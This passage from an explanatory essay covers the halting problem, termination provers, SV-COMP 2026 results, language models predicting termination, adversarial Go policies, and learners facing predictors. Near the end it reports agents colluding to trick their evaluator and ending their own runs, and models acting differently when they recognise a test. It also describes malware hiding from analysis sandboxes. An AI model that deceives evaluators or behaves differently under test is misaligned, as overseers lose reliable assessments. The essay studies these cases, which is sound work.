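Both numbers grow, but the gap y − x shrinks by 1 in every round, and the loop continues only while the gap is at least 1. If x starts at 0 and y at 5, the loop stops after five rounds. The gap is a ranking function, a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) traces the method to Turing, who used it in 1948, and credits Floyd with popularising it in 1967.

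A prover can find this ranking function by algebra. It assumes that the quantity has the form a·x + b·y + c and looks for numbers a, b and c that meet two requirements:

1. The quantity must never be negative while the loop is running. Adding the same number to x and y, however large or negative, does not affect whether x < y. The quantity would eventually become negative if such shifts changed it, so a + b must be 0.
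2. The quantity must fall by at least 1 per round. Each round changes it by 2a + b, so 2a + b must be −1 or less.

Choosing a = −1, b = 1 and c = 0 meets both requirements and gives y − x. This calculation covers infinitely many starting values, whereas each run of the loop tests only one.

Some loops need more than one quantity:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    ask the user for a number n
    if n is 0:
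        x = x - 1
    otherwise:
        x = n
        y = y - 1
```

The user can make x as large as they like, so nobody can say in advance how many rounds are left. But every round either lowers y, or leaves y unchanged and lowers x. Since y can fall only finitely often, and x only finitely often in between, the loop ends. The prover compares the pairs (y, x) in dictionary order, using x only when y is unchanged.

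According to *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023), provers favour such combinations because a single linear function often isn't enough, and the solvers they rely on handle non-linear arithmetic much less efficiently. Hamilton (2020), in *Distilling Programs to Prove Termination*, also describes a shift from looking for one ranking function to looking for a set of them.

### Why a prover may answer "unknown"

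Every program that always halts has a ranking function. If the program's next step depends only on its current state, the number of remaining steps is such a function. *The Automatic Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* (2010) therefore treats halting and having a ranking function as equivalent, and concludes that no program can always decide whether a ranking function exists. A practical prover searches a limited class of functions and returns "unknown" if it finds none that works.

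This can happen with a very short program:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x + y
    y = y - 1
```

If x starts at 1 and y at 3, x takes the values 1, 4, 6, 7, 7, 6, 4, 1 and −3, and the loop stops. It also stops from any other starting values, because y eventually becomes negative and x then falls in every round. Yet no linear function of x and y is a ranking function for this loop. A linear function that depends on y has no lower limit, since y can be any number, and x alone may rise at first. *Eventual Linear Ranking Functions* (2013) extends the search to linear functions that become ranking functions after finitely many rounds, which is enough to prove that this loop stops. No extension of the method can decide for every loop whether it stops, because it would then solve the halting problem.

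For some restricted kinds of loop, a termination checker never needs to answer "unknown". *Eventual Linear Ranking Functions* cites Braverman's proof of this for loops over the rational numbers in which each pass replaces the variables with fixed linear combinations of their old values. Termination is undecidable for various generalisations of these loops.

Like the analysis Steinhardt proposed for self-modifying programs, a sound prover may fail to approve a good program but never approves a bad one.

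### Results from the 2026 competition

Developers compare their tools every year in the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the 15th edition. The termination category had 2,146 C programs, of which SV-COMP (2026) lists 1,346 as always halting and 800 as able to run forever. Each tool could use up to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program.

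A tool that answers "can run forever" must supply a witness, a description of an endless run that a separate program can check. The tool earns 1 point if the witness passes and loses 16 if the program being analyzed always halts. A correct "always halts" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. With either answer, a tool gains points on average only if it is more than about 94% likely to be right, and otherwise it does better to abstain.

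The three best tools had these results:

| | PROTON | UAutomizer | AProVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1,780 (83%) | 1,558 (73%) | 1,011 (47%) |
| Right answer, but no confirmed witness | 162 | 5 | 42 |
| No valid answer | 203 | 583 | 1,093 |
| Wrongly answered "can run forever" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongly answered "always halts" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the three tools gave 4,559 answers, and only one was wrong. Graves-CPA, an older tool that no team currently maintains for the competition, did worse, finishing with −994 points.

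The tools would probably solve a smaller share of unfamiliar software. Every competition program comes with an expected answer, which excludes programs like Antihydra, whose halting is an open mathematical problem. The programs are also public, so teams can run their tools on them and fix mistakes before the final evaluation.

The record of no wrong "always halts" answers is not a guarantee either. The competition did not require a checked proof for this answer in 2026 because the format for such proofs was still on trial. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) describes PROTON as proving that some programs run forever and otherwise relying on "high-confidence" checks that a program halts, which are weaker than proofs.

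### Where the tools fail

SV-COMP also publishes scores for each kind of program. The last two rows of this table come from a separate category for larger software systems, which AProVE did not enter:

| Kind of program | Programs | Maximum score | PROTON | UAutomizer | AProVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on individual bits | 34 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 8 |
| Complex loops and recursion | 281 | 501 | 441 | 393 | 400 |
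| Memory allocated while running | 201 | 390 | 352 | 168 | 286 |
| Other | 1,630 | 2,544 | 2,184 | 1,910 | 1,287 |
| Linux device drivers | 215 | 257 | 37 | 201 | – |
| Code using the uthash library | 32 | 64 | 54 | 0 | – |

UAutomizer does well on the device drivers, where PROTON gets few points, but it gets none on the uthash programs, where PROTON does well. These failures therefore come mostly from the tools' methods. A developer who used both tools could settle many programs that one of them leaves open.

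Memory makes it hard to prove that a program ends because the proof can depend on how the data are connected. A loop that follows links from one list item to the next ends if the list has a last item, but runs forever if the links lead back to the first item. Computer arithmetic also makes this harder because stored numbers have a maximum size. An 8-bit counter, for example, goes from 255 back to 0, so a loop that adds 1 while the counter is at most 255 never ends, though it would end with ordinary whole numbers.

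The competition has no category for programs that consult a checker. A program that did the opposite of what PROTON predicts would have to contain PROTON or call it, and Sultan and colleagues describe the typical competition program as small and self-contained. The unsolved programs are evidence of limits on current methods, time and memory, but not of diagonal constructions in ordinary software.

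### Language models as termination predictors

Sultan and colleagues also tested whether language models can predict termination. They gave five models the 2,328 programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, collected 20 answers per program from each model, and scored the models by the competition's rules. In one test they scored a single answer drawn at random. In the other they drew ten and counted the result as "unknown" if any of the definite answers disagreed.

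| Model | Score with one answer | Score with ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum was 4,079. In the 2025 competition, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219, so the two best models would have come second and third. The comparison is not exact because the models ran on different hardware with different limits. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

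Most of the models improved greatly when they could abstain. Qwen3-32B gained 2,670 points by leaving 23% of the programs undecided. Disagreement among a model's own answers is therefore a useful sign that it may be wrong.

The models were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program could run forever, its witness passed the check only 41% of the time. This probably understates its ability, because Sultan and colleagues used one program to check witnesses, whereas the competition accepts a witness if any of several programs confirms it. They therefore also tried a simpler kind of evidence, a condition on the inputs that make the program run forever. One of their examples amounts to this loop:

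```
while y > 0:
    if x < 0:
        y = -x - 1
    otherwise:
        y = y - 1
```

The loop runs forever exactly when x < −1 and y > 0. If x is −5, every round sets y to 4. If x is −1, the first round sets y to 0 and the loop stops. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition 87% of the time on 40 short programs, and 77% of the time on another 40 whose conditions involved products or squares.

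Errors were more common in long programs. The programs GPT-5 wrongly said would always halt averaged about 13,500 tokens (fragments of words or code), compared with about 4,400 for those it correctly said would halt. Sultan and colleagues don't claim that length itself causes the errors. GPT-5 also failed on 15% of one group of programs in which several threads run at once, usually by raising a false alarm, and it sometimes misread the code. It made almost no errors on simple loops, arrays and recursion.

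The competition's programs and answers are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues argue that memorisation does not explain the results, partly because the models could state conditions that nobody had published. This is good evidence that the models do more than recall answers, but it comes from short programs. *CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced one of the five models, reports a related test on C programs translated into Python. CWM and Qwen3 each got about 94% right when they could reason before answering. The translation makes recalling an answer harder, but the original programs were public.

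The halting theorem applies to a language model that answers every question, so the model must be wrong about some program. In these tests it failed on long or complicated programs, none of them built to contradict it. A developer can make its errors less harmful by asking it for a ranking function instead of a verdict. If the model suggests y − x for the first loop above, a simple program can confirm that this quantity falls in every round and stays above 0 while the loop runs. A wrong suggestion wastes time but can't get a program that runs forever certified as halting. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) cites a 2025 version of PROTON that uses a language model to produce ranking functions.

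### Languages in which every program halts

Instead of analysing finished programs, a developer can use a total language, which accepts only programs that always halt. Coq, the proof checker that confirmed the fifth busy beaver value, contains such a language. It accepts a program that calls itself if each call works on a smaller part of the input:

```
sum(list):
    if the list is empty, return 0
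    otherwise, return the first item + sum(the rest of the list)
```

The rest of a list is always shorter than the list, so the list's length is a ranking function, and Coq can recognise this from the program's text. Nobody can write the program P from the halting proof in a language like Coq.

Many useful programs halt for less obvious reasons, and a total language rejects them until the programmer supplies the reason. For the loop in which x first rises and then falls, the programmer would have to find a quantity that falls in every round and prove that it does. A simple program can then check the code and proof together. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. In the 2026 competition, a program called Witch confirmed 1,298 witnesses of endless runs in about one second each, while PROTON needed about 44 seconds on average for each program it solved.

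Writing proofs takes a lot of work, and a total language cannot express some programs that always halt. One of them is an interpreter for the language itself, a program E that takes a program text p and an input x and returns what p returns on x. If the language could express E, it could also express the program D from the discussion of simulators, which runs a text on itself and adds one to the result. D would never return anything when run on its own text, but every program in a total language must return something. An ordinary language can express E, and E always halts because every program it interprets does. The diagonal construction here limits which programs people can write in a total language, but it does not make any checker give a wrong answer.

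The usual workaround is a step limit. A total language can express an interpreter that runs p for at most a million steps and returns "out of time" if p has not finished. It can also express a search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture among the first billion even numbers. To write the unlimited search, the programmer would first have to prove that a counterexample exists.

A program that always halts can still take a billion years or return the wrong result. Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to a total language, but whether a program gives acceptable output on every input can still be undecidable, as it was for the program that ran another for n steps. The programmer therefore also has to state correctly what the right output is and prove that the program produces it. A total language rules out programs that never halt, but it takes more work to use.

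### Software written to escape detection

People who write competition programs usually have no reason to hide what their code does, but malware writers do. Cohen's virus has to run its detector to defeat it, but real malware has an easier option. Analysts often run a suspicious program on an isolated machine and watch what it does. If the malware recognises this environment, it can behave harmlessly there, and an analyst who relies on the test may conclude that it is safe.

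Malware can recognise an analysis environment without simulating the checker. It doesn't need its own description, and it doesn't calculate the analyst's verdict or react to it. If the malware would do harm elsewhere, the verdict "malicious" is true whatever it does during the test, whereas either verdict on Cohen's virus would be false.

So no theorem prevents an analyst from classifying such a sample correctly. The analyst can make the isolated machine more like an ordinary one, or read the code without running it. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, so reading the code won't always be enough, but it may well work for this sample.

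Researchers can also detect evasion by running the same sample in both environments and comparing its behaviour, and they can use such comparisons to estimate how common evasion is. The count misses samples that recognise both environments as tests and stay quiet in both. It may also include samples that behaved differently only because a server they contact was unavailable during one of the runs. Even an accurate count would measure how often malware evades a particular test, not how often programs are undecidable.

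## Experiments with trained systems that predict or oppose a predictor

Malware authors write their evasions by hand, but training that rewards a program for beating a particular system can produce an opponent without anyone designing its moves. Researchers have trained such opponents against programs that play Go. Other experiments put a learner in an environment that predicts it, ask language models to forecast their own answers, or let programs read each other's code. Each of these experiments lacks at least one of the five conditions that the halting proof needs.

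### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

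They trained a second network, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from them. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The training worked like this:

1. To choose a move, the adversary explores possible continuations. Whenever it is KataGo's turn in one of them, the adversary queries KataGo's network to see how KataGo would probably reply.
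2. The adversary learns only from its own turns, so it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. Once the adversary wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo, or one that searches more.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

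Repeating the training against the repaired KataGo produced an adversary with a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
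| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo takes more than an hour per move at 10 million visits, even on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence.

The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

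### What retraining changed

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, a new network won all 50 games against the original adversary while searching only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as before. It won 47% of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 visits per move, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring, but in a slightly different way.

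Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's continued practice on such positions. For another, they alternated between the two sides for nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. They also trained a new Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the design of KataGo's network was to blame. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

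| Defence | New adversary's method | KataGo's or new program's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice until December 2023 | Inducing a needless gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice until December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice until May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
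| Nine rounds, same separate adversary | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games after using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into training the defended program, but it made little progress against deeper search. Because the transformer was also vulnerable to the ring attack, Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the likely cause, since a program then plays only against an opponent that chooses moves the way it does.

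This resembles the repair of `halts`, except that the halting proof guarantees that every repair of `halts` fails, and nothing guarantees that every repair of a Go program will. The rules of Go allow only finitely many games, so at least one of the two players has a strategy that never loses, although nobody can calculate it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and that over the nine rounds the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, or that the program could keep learning while somebody attacks it. Continued learning would remove an advantage that the adversary had in all these experiments, where it could train after its victim had stopped.

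The adversary meets several of the five conditions. It has access to KataGo's reactions, and KataGo has to choose a move. Because the adversary makes only legal moves, it is one of the players that KataGo should be able to beat. It doesn't use a description of itself, but it queries KataGo's network about positions that arise in its own game, and Putnam's sequence needed no more self-reference than that.

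The attack on KataGo clearly lacks one condition of the diagonal construction, an opposing response without a fixed point. KataGo forecasts that it will win, and the adversary makes this forecast false. If KataGo had forecast that it would lose, the adversary would not have thrown the game to prove it wrong, so the forecast would have been correct. The ring attack also has a correct answer, which Tseng and colleagues say people can easily teach to novices.

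A result from a card game suggests that the gap between ordinary strength and resistance to attack also exists outside Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents for the game Legends of Code and Magic were closely matched against each other but differed by 28 points against a learner trained to exploit them. The evidence is thin because it comes from one training run per defence.

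### Learners whose environment predicts them

In the Go experiments, the trained system predicts its opponent, whereas in Newcomb's problem the environment predicts the agent. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when an agent learns such a problem by trial and error.

They consider learners that keep an estimate of the average reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate, while still trying the others now and then. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner takes one box, and fills that box with probability p. The full box is worth 10 and the extra box 5. The learner's experience depends on p:

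| p | Average reward for taking one box | Average reward for taking both | Average over the learner's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At every value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner takes both more and more often, and its average reward falls towards 5 wherever it started. This can happen even if all its estimates are accurate. The learner would have to compare the rows of the table to find out that always taking one box is best, and it never does.

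Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a learner settles on a policy, keeps trying every action, and comes to estimate the actions' values accurately, the policy must be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring can also settle on one box, because it may never find out that taking both would have paid more.

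The effect can occur without an artificial predictor. Bell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving looks good. Once many such cars drive carefully and people know it, drivers cut them off more, and careful driving takes longer than the experiment suggested. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly like this, since most of what a car meets on the road depends on its actions, not its general policy.

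### Learners that never settle

In other problems, the learner may never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death picks each city with the same probability as the learner does, and the learner earns 10 if it survives. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. The common ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value except in rare random trials, so it can never choose evenly between the two cities.

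Suppose the learner goes to its favourite city 99% of the time. Death also goes there 99% of the time, so the learner survives only about 2% of the time. Its estimate for that city falls until the other city looks better, and then it switches and Death switches too.

A softmax learner turns its estimates into probabilities, so an action that looks slightly better is only slightly more likely. It becomes more decisive as a setting called the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues simulated this learner in a variant where it earns 5 instead of 0 if it meets Death in Aleppo. The ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which makes both cities worth 6.67 on average. In many thousands of runs of 5,000 steps, the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

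But slow cooling is not always enough. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. Near that policy, the softmax learner's experience pushes it further away, and they prove that with probability 1 it never settles on a policy.

Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, with a win scoring 1 and a loss scoring −10. When the learner mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper looks best. Once the learner moves to paper, the opponent does too, and scissors looks best. In five runs, the learner went round in cycles that grew longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that such learners never settle in this game.

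These failures have a different cause from the one in the halting proof. Bell and colleagues use the same fixed-point theorem as for reflective oracles to prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the learner's probabilities. The learner can't reach that policy or can't stay there, like a pollster whose repeated corrections overshoot. They think continuous responses are realistic because even an environment that had the agent's source code would usually have to run it many times to estimate its probabilities, so a small change in those probabilities would change the response only a little.

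The learner sees only the rewards that follow the prediction, not the prediction itself, and updates its estimates from those rewards. The simulated learners were tiny, with one number per action, although the theorem about ratifiable policies covers neural networks whose estimates become accurate.

One remedy is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In the Newcomb table, such a learner would compare the values in the last column and take one box. Bell and colleagues mention early work on this but say that whether it is practical remains to be seen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes another agent for small Newcomb-like problems. The agent considers a range of possible environments and tries to maximize the lowest average reward it might get.

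Besides reading off probabilities, an environment can simulate the agent and respond to what it *would* have done. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose running an agent through a collection of such environments to measure how well it takes its own behaviour into account. The researchers write the environments, and the trained agent is the system that each environment consults. Such an environment could be a pathological instance if someone programmed it to do the opposite of whatever the simulated agent predicts.

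### Language models that forecast their own answers

The third experiment, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), has no opponent and tests how well language models can predict themselves. Suppose a model would complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers describe this request to the model and ask what the second character of its answer would be. The correct forecast is "u". For other requests, they ask whether the answer would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning.

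The models were bad at this until Binder and colleagues trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. On types of task that the training had not included, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To find out whether the model was only learning general patterns, they also trained a different model on the same examples:

| Model whose answers are forecast | Forecasts by the model itself | Forecasts by the other model |
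|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o is generally more capable. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama stopped improving at about 35% accuracy. The older GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

In a further test, GPT-4o's behaviour was changed by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, with no questions about itself in the training data. Where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So the model wasn't just repeating facts about itself that it had learned earlier.

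Binder and colleagues suggest that the network works out its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about, all in one pass. They didn't test this mechanism directly, but it would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the response was long, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. The advantage in self-prediction also disappeared for some short answers. When predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

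This is reasonable evidence that a model can have information about its own behaviour that another model can't easily learn from examples. But more than half of the forecasts in the main experiment were wrong, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to know what a model would do can run it. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

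The experiment has a form of self-reference, but the forecast cannot influence the answer because they come from separate conversations. A correct forecast therefore always exists, as in Newcomb's problem with closed boxes. An experimenter could connect the two conversations by showing the model its forecast and telling it to do the opposite. A model that followed this instruction would behave like Ismael's box with the red and green lights, so the test would measure only how reliably the model follows instructions.

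In a single pass, a model could not follow an instruction to work out its final answer and then give a different one, because the answer it worked out would then not be its final answer. The pass always ends, so the model will still output something, but that output will not satisfy the instruction.

### Language models that write programs for games

Open-source games, in which programs read each other's code, come closer to the situation in the halting proof. Until recently, theorists wrote most of these programs by hand, such as programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write them.

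The first experiment tested whether models can predict a program's behavior from its text. Models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings, so it wasn't relying on names such as "Tit-for-Tat". Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

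These programs don't query the model, and running one for ten rounds answers the question. The test therefore measures how well a model reads code and provides no evidence about undecidability.

In the main experiment, two copies of Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program that received the opposing program's source code as input. The programs played ten rounds, and then each copy could read the other's code and write a new program. This happened ten times per run, with ten runs per pairing. The instructions told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid and lose two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of their colour.

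Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that the programs examined the opposing code most in the first of the ten repetitions and much less afterwards. Yet the models continued to react to each other. A language model acting as judge classified only 9.9% of the later programs as developed independently of the opponent's previous one. So the models increasingly did the predicting between games, when they rewrote their programs, and the programs reacted to the moves their opponents had made. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and often copied the opponent's last move.

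One program in the coin game, written by a model instructed to deceive, did simulate its opponent. For each of its possible moves, it calculated a reply using its own simple greedy rule instead of running the opponent's code, then chose the move with the best result. The deceptive models gained only moderately from the cooperative ones and didn't score much higher than their opponents.

An opponent in this setting could have everything the program P has, since it receives the code of the program trying to predict it. But these games give players no reason to falsify every prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who would return cooperation gains if the other player correctly predicts this. Matching pennies would give one of the players such a reason, and it would then be natural to write a program that runs its opponent's code on its own text.

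In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) mention the endless regress that can follow if two programs simulate each other, and their theory assumes that all programs halt when they meet. They also study programs that get only partial information about their opponents, which is closer to the position of most AI systems. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible and more likely to spread. The researchers defined the programs themselves, so the result doesn't establish that trained systems would behave this way.

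### What the nearest cases lack

None of these trained systems implements the full diagonal construction. The predictors all have to give a definite answer, and the systems they face are legitimate opponents or subjects, so the experiments differ in the other three conditions:

| Trained system | Access to the verdict | Self-reference | Opposing response with no fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary against KataGo | Yes, it queries KataGo's network | Only through positions in its own game | No, a forecast of defeat would come true |
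| ε-greedy learner in Death in Damascus | No, it only sees later rewards | No | Only because it can't choose evenly |
| Language model forecasting itself | No, the conversations are separate | Yes, by training on its own answers | No |
| Programs by language models | Yes, they receive the opposing code | Available | No, a correct prediction can help both sides |

The Go adversary is the closest that training has come to producing a diagonal agent, because it actively makes KataGo's forecast false. But training rewarded it for winning, not for being unpredictable, so it has no incentive to contradict a forecast that it will win.

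The same is true of systems that try to pass a test. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. According to these reports, agents worked together to trick their evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Such agents try to learn how the evaluator reaches its verdict, but they also aim for one particular verdict. If the evaluator concluded that they were cheating, it would be right. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. They need no copy of the tester to do this, just as malware needs none to stay inactive on an analyst's machine.

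A programmer can add the missing condition by replacing `halts` in the program P with a language model. But the opposition then comes from P and requires no training.
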